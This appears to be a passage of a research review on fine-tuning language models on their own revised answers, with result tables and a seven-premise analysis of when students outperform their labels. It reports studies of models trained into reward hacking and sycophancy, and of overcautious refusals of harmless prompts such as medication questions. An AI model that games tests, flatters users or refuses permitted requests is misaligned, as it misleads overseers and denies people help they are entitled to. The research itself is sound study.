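| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

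The harm occurred only in programming, where Zhang and colleagues found their gains. On the other tests, even unchecked solutions helped. But Lee and Liang had discarded replies with incomplete reasoning or no final answer, so the model may simply have learned to finish more often.

The sampling settings may explain why the two studies disagree about programming. Lee and Liang used a looser cut-off of 95%, which removes fewer improbable tokens, and they used a temperature of 0.8 rather than raising it to preserve alternatives.

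The amount of repetition also differed. Lee and Liang's recipe has 4,000 training steps with 64 examples each. With one solution for each of their 9,168 programming questions, that is about 28 passes through the data, compared with about five in mathematics. The model may have memorised its own wrong solutions over so many passes. Zhang and colleagues' recipe comes to about eight passes if each training sequence held one solution, and their learning rate peaked at a quarter of Lee and Liang's. Stopping earlier wouldn't obviously have helped Lee and Liang, because they chose the checkpoint that did best on separate validation problems and the score still fell from 70.6% to 68.7%. Neither team tried the other's recipe, so the cause is unknown.

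For the self-approved version, the model wrote eight solutions to each question. It then checked whether each solution fitted the question, contained factual or logical errors, and was completely correct. It made each check five times, and Lee and Liang kept only the solutions that passed every time. A weaker filter, with four solutions and one round of checks, left both programming scores below their starting values. The scores are noisy, though. With three rounds of checks instead of five, the result on AIME 2026 was 61.0% instead of 69.3%, a surprisingly large difference for such a small change.

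Lee and Liang also compared the student with the full procedure that had produced its labels. In this procedure, the original model writes up to eight solutions to each test problem and checks them all, which takes up to 168 model calls per problem. Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT with the procedure, while the student scored 69.3% and 46.0% with a single call per problem. Across three model sizes, the student was ahead in five of six comparisons, by 0.7 to 2 points, and behind by 3 points in the other. These differences are too small to show that the student outperformed the procedure, but it came close to matching it with far fewer model calls.

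### Revising after the model's own verdict

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, the model could reject a bad solution but not repair it. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) let the model do both in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which from each person's statements. Puzzles with more people are harder. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could measure how close self-training came to training with true answers.

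Each Gemma 3 model wrote a solution, judged it, and revised it in response to its own feedback. Qi and colleagues kept a pair of solutions only if the model had judged the first one wrong and its revision right. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision. They used puzzles with two or three people for training and puzzles with two to eight for testing. The table gives average accuracy:

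| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, no revision | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers, no revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Training on its own revisions did not improve the smallest model, although training on true answers improved it by 4.7 points. Qi and colleagues report that smaller models often made correct solutions wrong when revising them. The larger models did much better. With self-revision, the 12B model reached a reported 98.5% of the accuracy it had with true answers, but that figure includes the accuracy it had before training. True answers improved the 12B model by 6.1 points and self-revision improved it by 5.3, or 87% as much. For the 4B model, self-revision produced 72% of the improvement from true answers.

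In that version, the researchers used the true answers only to sort first attempts into right and wrong, and the models didn't revise their solutions. True answers might have helped more if the models had also revised, so the last column isn't an upper limit for revision with perfect judgement.

The improvement carried over only partly to harder puzzles. On puzzles with two or three people, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.8%. On those with six to eight people, it rose from 10.3% to 17.1%, compared with 21.4% for the version trained on true answers. The 12B model's accuracy on these larger puzzles rose from 24.4% to 27.5%, about as much as with true answers. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on 20,000 open-ended reasoning questions, using its own verdicts without revisions. Its scores on four mathematics tests changed by −0.2 to +2.9 points. They suspect that the model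 can't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one when the question has no simple answer to check.

The students in these experiments were better than their starting models. The results don't show whether the students were also better than the revisions they were trained on, because Qi and colleagues report no accuracy for the revisions. Qi and colleagues also trained on pairs, which may have produced a larger gain than ordinary fine-tuning on the same revisions would.

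### A request to improve the draft

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used a procedure much closer to revision fine-tuning. The model wrote a draft, picking the most probable token at each step. It then received the question and the draft, with a request to review the draft and write an improved final version. They fine-tuned the same model on the questions and final versions. They didn't use a principle, a verdict or correct answers.

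To study how such training affects bad behaviour, the researchers first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. Some learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Some learned to give risky financial advice or similarly unsafe answers, and then became harmful on other subjects too. Others learned to rely on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The last group learned a form of sycophancy, in which they confirmed whatever answer a user suggested to an arithmetic problem, even if it was wrong.

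After training on self-revisions, reward hacking decreased in 80% of runs and broader harmfulness decreased in about three quarters, but sycophancy usually got worse. Africa and Mani also tested six other training methods. Depending on the method, sycophancy decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs. These percentages count the runs in which a behaviour decreased, so they don't measure how large the changes were.

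Revision may have contributed little to the improvements. Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning the model on its own outputs, without any selection, explained much of the decrease in reward hacking and general harmfulness. Revising the drafts did, however, contribute to the increase in sycophancy.

They suggest that this kind of training reinforces stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. The way the model writes its drafts could cause this. Suppose it exploits the test in 30% of its sampled replies to one prompt and agrees with a wrong answer in 70% of its replies to another. If the model always writes its most probable reply, the first behaviour disappears from the drafts and the second appears in all of them. Unless the revision changes this, the student learns to exploit the test less and to agree more. The request for an improved version also doesn't indicate that agreeing with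 the user is a fault.

The starting models in this experiment had been trained to misbehave, and further training on almost anything might have weakened some of those habits. The result for sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because sycophancy increased. As with the puzzles, the experiment compares the student with its starting model, not with its revisions.

### Principles and an outside judge

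Revision instructions can also specify what the model should treat as a fault. In Bai and colleagues' original 2022 experiment, human raters judged the supervised student more harmless but less helpful than the helpful model that wrote the drafts. The raters did not compare the student's replies with the revisions it was trained on, so the result shows that the student was more harmless than the model that wrote the drafts, but not whether it improved on those labels.

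Zhang's replication with Llama 3-8B used more outside information at several points. Before the model wrote any drafts, Zhang taught it to follow instructions using a public dataset of replies by GPT-4, a much stronger model. In the supervised stage, Zhang then fine-tuned the model on its revisions, which were guided by Anthropic's published principles. In the preference stage, the fine-tuned model answered each hostile question twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

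After both stages, the share of hostile prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The model also became less helpful. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell by one point.

Zhang did not score the model between the two stages, so the drop in harmful answers could come from the revisions, from GPT-4o's choices, or from both. The result shows that the whole procedure made the model safer than it was at the start, but not that training on self-revisions contributed. Zhang also did not score the revisions, so the result can't show whether the student was better than them.

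The clearest evidence about the supervised stage is that the final model ended some replies by thanking the user and wishing them a great day over and over again. Zhang traces this to the repeated emojis in the revisions. If that is right, the student learned a general habit of repetition from the errors in its labels and applied it to whole sentences. Zhang suggests that a larger model would have coped better, but didn't train one or repeat the experiment without the emojis.

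### Revisions checked against the right answers

A developer who has the correct answers can check every revision before training on it. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics and programming problems. The model wrote a solution, and a program checked the final result. If the result was right, the researchers had the model rephrase its solution. If it was wrong, they told the model so and had it start over. They kept only the correct revisions, about 6,000 in all.

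Their training kept the drafts, unlike revision fine-tuning. In one of two tasks, the student learned to write the whole sequence, including a wrong draft, a verdict that it was wrong, and the correct revision. In the other, it learned to write the revision when given the draft and the verdict. This taught the student to correct itself mid-reply but also made its replies very long.

A second phase shortened them. The student answered new questions directly, and a frozen copy of the model from the first phase served as its teacher. The teacher saw each answer and whether it was right, and computed how probable each possible next token would be in a revised version. The student learned to match these probabilities without seeing the verdict. Its replies became about half as long. The table gives average scores on eight tests:

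| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| The model's own correct first attempts | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Drafts with correct revisions | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| The same, followed by the second phase | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Much of the gain came from checking the answers. Without any revision, training on correct first attempts improved Qwen by 4.5 points and Olmo by 5.6. Adding the revisions brought a further 3.3 and 3.6 points before the second phase, though part of this may come from the extra computation in longer replies rather than from better answers. The final Qwen model used fewer tokens than models trained with the competing methods, so extra length can't explain its lead.

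The original model's results show that much depended on the filter. Before training, Qwen gained only 1.1 points on AIME 2024 from revising its answers, even though He and colleagues told it whether each one was right. A student that learned to reproduce all of those revisions perfectly, good and bad, would have gained about one point. After both training phases, the student's direct answers to AIME 2024 questions were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the original model. The student therefore did much better than the original model did by drafting and revising.

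But this doesn't show that the student corrected its teacher's mistakes. He and colleagues had already removed the revisions with wrong results, so the labels in the first phase were much better than the model's typical revision. The model could not have made this selection without the right answers.

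## Checking the conditions for self-revisions

The theories of noisy labels, self-training and weak-to-strong generalization suggest that a student could correct some of the errors in its teacher's revisions. Together, they give an argument with seven premises:

1. On every kind of prompt, right revisions outnumber wrong ones.
2. The errors are scattered, not shared between many prompts or between teacher and student.
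3. Wrong revisions have neighbours that the teacher revised correctly.
4. Prompts that need different answers are not neighbours.
5. The student treats neighbours alike.
6. The student can't fit the errors cheaply, or stops training before it does.
7. The student knows something that the labels lack.

No single theory needs all seven conditions. A student can average out random errors without relying on neighbouring examples, and it can correct non-random errors if the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. If one condition is false, that rules out one way that training on self-revisions could produce a gain, but others may remain.

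### The same error rate with opposite outcomes

Suppose a model has revised its answers to 10,000 prompts, and 20% of the revisions are wrong. A quarter of the prompts are harmless questions about medication, such as what to do after missing a dose of an antibiotic. In one case, the errors are spread evenly over all subjects and have nothing in common. In the other, the critiques wrongly classify medication as a dangerous subject, so 2,000 of the 2,500 revised answers to medication questions are refusals, and all the other revisions are right.

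| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong revisions on medication | 500 of 2,500 | 2,000 of 2,500 |
| Wrong revisions on other subjects | 1,500 of 7,500 | 0 of 7,500 |
| Error rate of the revisions | 20% | 20% |
| Student that gives the most common kind of reply | 0% | 25% |
| Student that samples at temperature 1 | 20% | 20% |

A student that gives each kind of prompt its most common kind of reply corrects all the scattered errors. In the clustered case, the same student refuses every medication question, including the 500 that its teacher answered well. In both cases, a student that samples at temperature 1 is only as accurate as its labels.

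These refusals are fictional, and the evidence on real ones is mixed. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a study of models that check cancer-treatment recommendations, cites a benchmark on which models refused some safe medical prompts and complied with some harmful ones. But *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals among 1,600 answers to medical questions with altered evidence.

### Several properties instead of one true label

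The theories assume that each input has one right label, but a question about a missed dose of medicine has many good answers. An experimenter can get around this by judging each reply yes or no on truth, harm and helpfulness, then checking the theories' assumptions for one property at a time.

In the clustered case, this shows that the errors are failures of helpfulness. A polite refusal makes no false claim and gives no dangerous advice, so all 2,500 medication revisions pass on truth and harm. Only 500 pass on helpfulness, and a developer who measured only harm would miss the 2,000 that fail.

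*AMARIS* (2026), a system that improves scoring guides for reinforcement learning, has a guide for medical replies that makes similar distinctions. A reply earns 1 point for avoiding harmful advice and 0.9 for standard guidance that includes when to seek help. It loses 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without suggesting next steps. A bare refusal avoids harmful advice, so it still totals 0.25 on these items and can look mildly good if only the total is considered.

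To judge each property separately, the experimenter needs a reliable judge for each one and has to decide how helpful a reply must be to pass.

### Premise 1: right revisions are in the majority

This premise can fail even when the overall error rate is only 20%, as the clustered case shows. Lang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory, that in every class the teacher mislabels less than half of the inputs it labels.

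*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question and compared each model's average accuracy over the wordings with the accuracy of a majority vote among its answers. The vote's accuracy is roughly what a student would achieve by giving the model's most common answer to every wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, voting raised accuracy for all six models that were right more than half of the time and lowered it for five of the seven that were right less than half of the time.

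Some models are also wrong more often than right about what to refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, each preceded by a safety instruction. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of them, so a student that followed the majority of its replies would refuse all prompts of this kind. The newer Qwen 3 8B refused fewer than 5%.

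The premise therefore holds for many kinds of prompt and fails for some. Neither study examined revisions, but a developer could check them with fairly little work by grading a small random sample. If 80% of the medication revisions are wrong, there is only about a 0.3% chance that at least half of a random sample of 20 are right. It is harder to know which kinds of prompt to check.

### Premise 2: the errors are scattered

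A student that starts as a copy of its teacher tends to make the same errors, but it isn't given the critique prompt, which may have caused some of the teacher's errors. Whether the student can outperform the teacher therefore depends largely on whether the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 16 times, once with the most probable answer and 15 times with random sampling. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more.

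Tan and colleagues also had four models judge whether their own answers were true. They measured how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, which would be 50% of the time for a judge that guesses. Across two sets of questions, this happened 67% to 85% of the time when the errors varied, but only 53% to 75% when they were self-consistent. So a model's critique is least likely to catch the errors the model makes every time, and drawing more revisions can't average these out.

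Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time. The Llama model is much larger, which probably explains part of the difference. But a student from another family would still start without many of the fixed errors its teacher has, all of which a copy of the teacher would share.

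Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For the 8B model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, wrong answers matched 60% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it. Wrong answers picked at random would match about 11% of the time. The rate rose in all ten combinations of test and model size. Reasoning also made wrong answers less frequent, so it didn't make voting less useful overall. Drafting and criticising an answer may have a similar effect, but Althoubi didn't test revisions.

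These studies measured errors that a model repeats on one question. They don't show how many different prompts lead to the same fault, which is the difference between the two versions of the medication example. Some faults, such as the emojis in Zhang's revisions, clearly recur across prompts. The premise mostly fails for a student that shares its teacher's weights.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

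A model that preferred its own writing would be a poor critic of it. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that six models favoured their own output in tasks such as translation and mathematics, and that this bias grew as they refined that output. The text became more fluent but didn't necessarily improve in the way the prompt asked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a similar result from a study of literary translation, where refinement moved the text towards the refining model's usual style more than it corrected the draft's errors.

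Later work suggests that much of the apparent bias has other causes. A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares its ratings with independent judgements of quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point to question difficulty. When a question is too hard for a model, it judges all answers to that question unreliably, whoever wrote them. They therefore compared how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer with how often it preferred an equally inferior one by another model. On average, this unreliability accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

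When Qwen2.5-7B's own answer to an open-ended request was the worse of two, the model still gave it a 37.6% chance of being better, but only 4.9 percentage points of this were specific to its own answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the self-specific part was 22.9 points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, this part was zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 11.9 points at 32 billion. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality, but large differences between judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a bias can also extend to related models.

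A model may approve a bad answer because it favors its own writing or because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. The error survives either way, but the remedies differ. Another critic of equal ability would remove the favoritism, but it would help with hard questions only if it had information that the first model lacked. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers, almost all recent systems for refining answers rely on an outside signal, such as a program's output or a source they look up.

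### Premise 3: wrong revisions have rightly revised neighbours

For free-form text, this premise requires the teacher to have revised enough paraphrases of the same prompt correctly.

Faghih and colleagues' voting results show that this varies greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, voting over the wordings beat the average wording for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers must have been to problems that the model solved in most other wordings. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, voting lowered the accuracy of 11 models and raised it for only one. Faghih and colleagues treated all wrong answers to a factual question as the same answer, which makes it easier for wrong answers to outvote the right one. But even the best model was right less than 40% of the time, so most of the wrong answers were probably to questions that the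 model also got wrong in most other wordings.

The evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts, but the comparison flagged 41% of Mistral's refusals as severely inconsistent with its accepted prompts and only 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same error rate can therefore have different patterns of errors. However, the inconsistency score combines differences in wording with differences in the model's token probabilities. The theory depends on how many paraphrases of a refused prompt the model accepts, which the score doesn't measure.

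In the clustered medication example, the outcome depends on what triggers the refusals. If the trigger is a single word, such as "overdose", the model will answer paraphrases that avoid it, and the student can learn from those answers. If the trigger is the topic of medication itself, the model will refuse nearly every paraphrase.

### Premise 4: prompts that need different answers are not neighbours

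A parent might ask, "How much ibuprofen can I give my son?" and a pet owner, "How much ibuprofen can I give my cat?" The boy's dose depends mainly on his weight, but the cat should have none because ibuprofen is poisonous to cats. A student model that ignores small differences in wording could tell the pet owner to give a child's dose.

Harmless requests can also resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest, a common test of how models handle such requests, has 250 of them and 200 unsafe prompts. In *Safe Transformer* (2026), one model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones.

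Training on a model's own refusals can cause this. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They kept the refusals that a filter model accepted, then trained Qwen to give them without the instruction. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. The number of safe XSTest prompts it refused also rose, from 5 to 185, although the training prompts had all been about politics. Qwen was trained only on refusals, for up to 12 passes. Bai and colleagues trained for a single pass and mixed in helpful replies to ordinary requests, which should limit the damage.

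López-Ávila and colleagues then added pairs of requests on the same topic, one manipulative and one harmless. On new pairs, wrong refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals of the manipulative one fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A student can therefore learn to tell such prompts apart if its training data include both kinds, but a set of hostile prompts with their revisions contains mostly one kind.

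The premise fails for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where developers most want safety training to work. Tests like XSTest collect such requests on purpose, so their results don't show how common these requests are in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues' theorem can guarantee a gain only if such requests make up less than about 4% of inputs.

### Premise 5: the student treats neighbours alike

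Language models are only moderately consistent when a question is reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to all six wordings of a multiple-choice question in about 70% to 85% of cases. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting free-form answers in up to 47% of their sets of paraphrases.

The student needs to treat neighbouring prompts alike, and wrong revisions need correctly revised neighbours. These requirements also conflict when the student and teacher start with the same weights. A model that treats different wordings of a question alike will revise them all well or all badly, so its wrong revisions will have only wrong neighbours. The student can therefore benefit only if training makes it more consistent than its teacher was, or if the critiques caused inconsistencies that the model's direct answers don't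 have. Noisy Student made its students more consistent by distorting their inputs. Revision fine-tuning has no such step, though a developer could add one by pairing each revision with several paraphrases of its prompt.

The best reply to this objection is that pretraining may already supply enough consistency, as it apparently did for Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student on negative reviews. The spread of refusals in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment also shows that a language model can apply what it learns far beyond its training prompts.

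But consistency helps only if the more common answer is right. In the clustered case, consistency would spread the refusals to the 500 medication questions that the teacher answered well. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes than less consistent models with similar medical knowledge. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes were.

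Misleading context can also change answers that a model gives consistently. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. A mistaken critique is also misleading context, so it could lead a model to replace even a very consistent right answer with a wrong one.

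### Premise 6: the errors are expensive to fit

The 2,000 scattered errors have no common pattern, so the student could reproduce them only by memorising which revisions are wrong. A list of 2,000 exceptions among 10,000 prompts takes about 7,200 bits, or less than a kilobyte. A model with billions of parameters could easily store that list, but it is unlikely to memorise the errors in a single pass over the training data.

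In the clustered case, the student needs to learn only one rule, to refuse questions about medication. It can learn this early in the pass, and if training stopped before then, the student would miss much of what it could learn from the good revisions. The premise therefore holds only for isolated errors.

### Premise 7: the student knows something that the labels lack

A student that is a copy of its teacher lacks a stronger student's extra knowledge, but it may still have abilities that the labels don't show. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly after failing on the original. In the medication example, the drafts may have contained good answers before the critiques led to refusals. If so, the student would start out able to answer the questions, but training on 2,000 refusals would make it less likely to do so.

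Defenders of self-revision can reply that the principle in the prompt supplies information that a bare self-label lacks. López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment supports this. Without an instruction to refuse, Qwen3-8B refused 9.5% of the manipulative test requests. With one, it produced an acceptable refusal for 80.1% of the training prompts on the first attempt, and retries with stronger instructions raised this to 99.8%.

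Without the instruction, the trained student refused 84.8% of the test requests. It did far better than the original model without the instruction, and slightly better than that model's first attempts with it. But it did worse than its labels, nearly all of which were refusals. This comparison is rough because the training and test prompts were different.

However, the premise requires the student to have an advantage over the labels, and the principle only gives the teacher an advantage over the student. The principle can therefore explain why the student does better than the drafts, but not why it would do better than the revisions.

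### The verdicts

The table applies to a student that starts as a copy of its teacher and trains once on the revisions. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary answers and refusals, so the verdicts on revisions are partly inferred from related tasks.

| Premise | What it means for free-form text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right revisions are in the majority | On each kind of prompt, most revisions pass on truth, harm and helpfulness | Partly holds. It fails for obscure facts and, in some models, for harmless prompts that look risky |
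| 2. Errors are scattered | Faults differ between prompts, and between teacher and student | Mostly fails, because a copy of the teacher starts with its fixed errors |
| 3. Wrong revisions have rightly revised neighbours | The teacher revises most paraphrases of the prompt well | Not measured for revisions. For direct answers, it often holds in arithmetic but rarely for obscure facts |
| 4. Prompts that need different answers are not neighbours | No small change of wording changes which reply is right | Fails near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Its frequency elsewhere is unknown |
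| 5. The student treats neighbours alike | It gives equivalent replies to paraphrases | Partly holds. Nobody has measured whether training on revisions makes a student more consistent than its teacher |
| 6. Errors are expensive to fit | The student would have to memorise them one by one | Holds for isolated errors in a single pass, fails for shared ones |
| 7. The student knows something the labels lack | It can give a good reply where the revision is bad | Partly holds where a critique spoiled a good draft, fails where the model doesn't know better |
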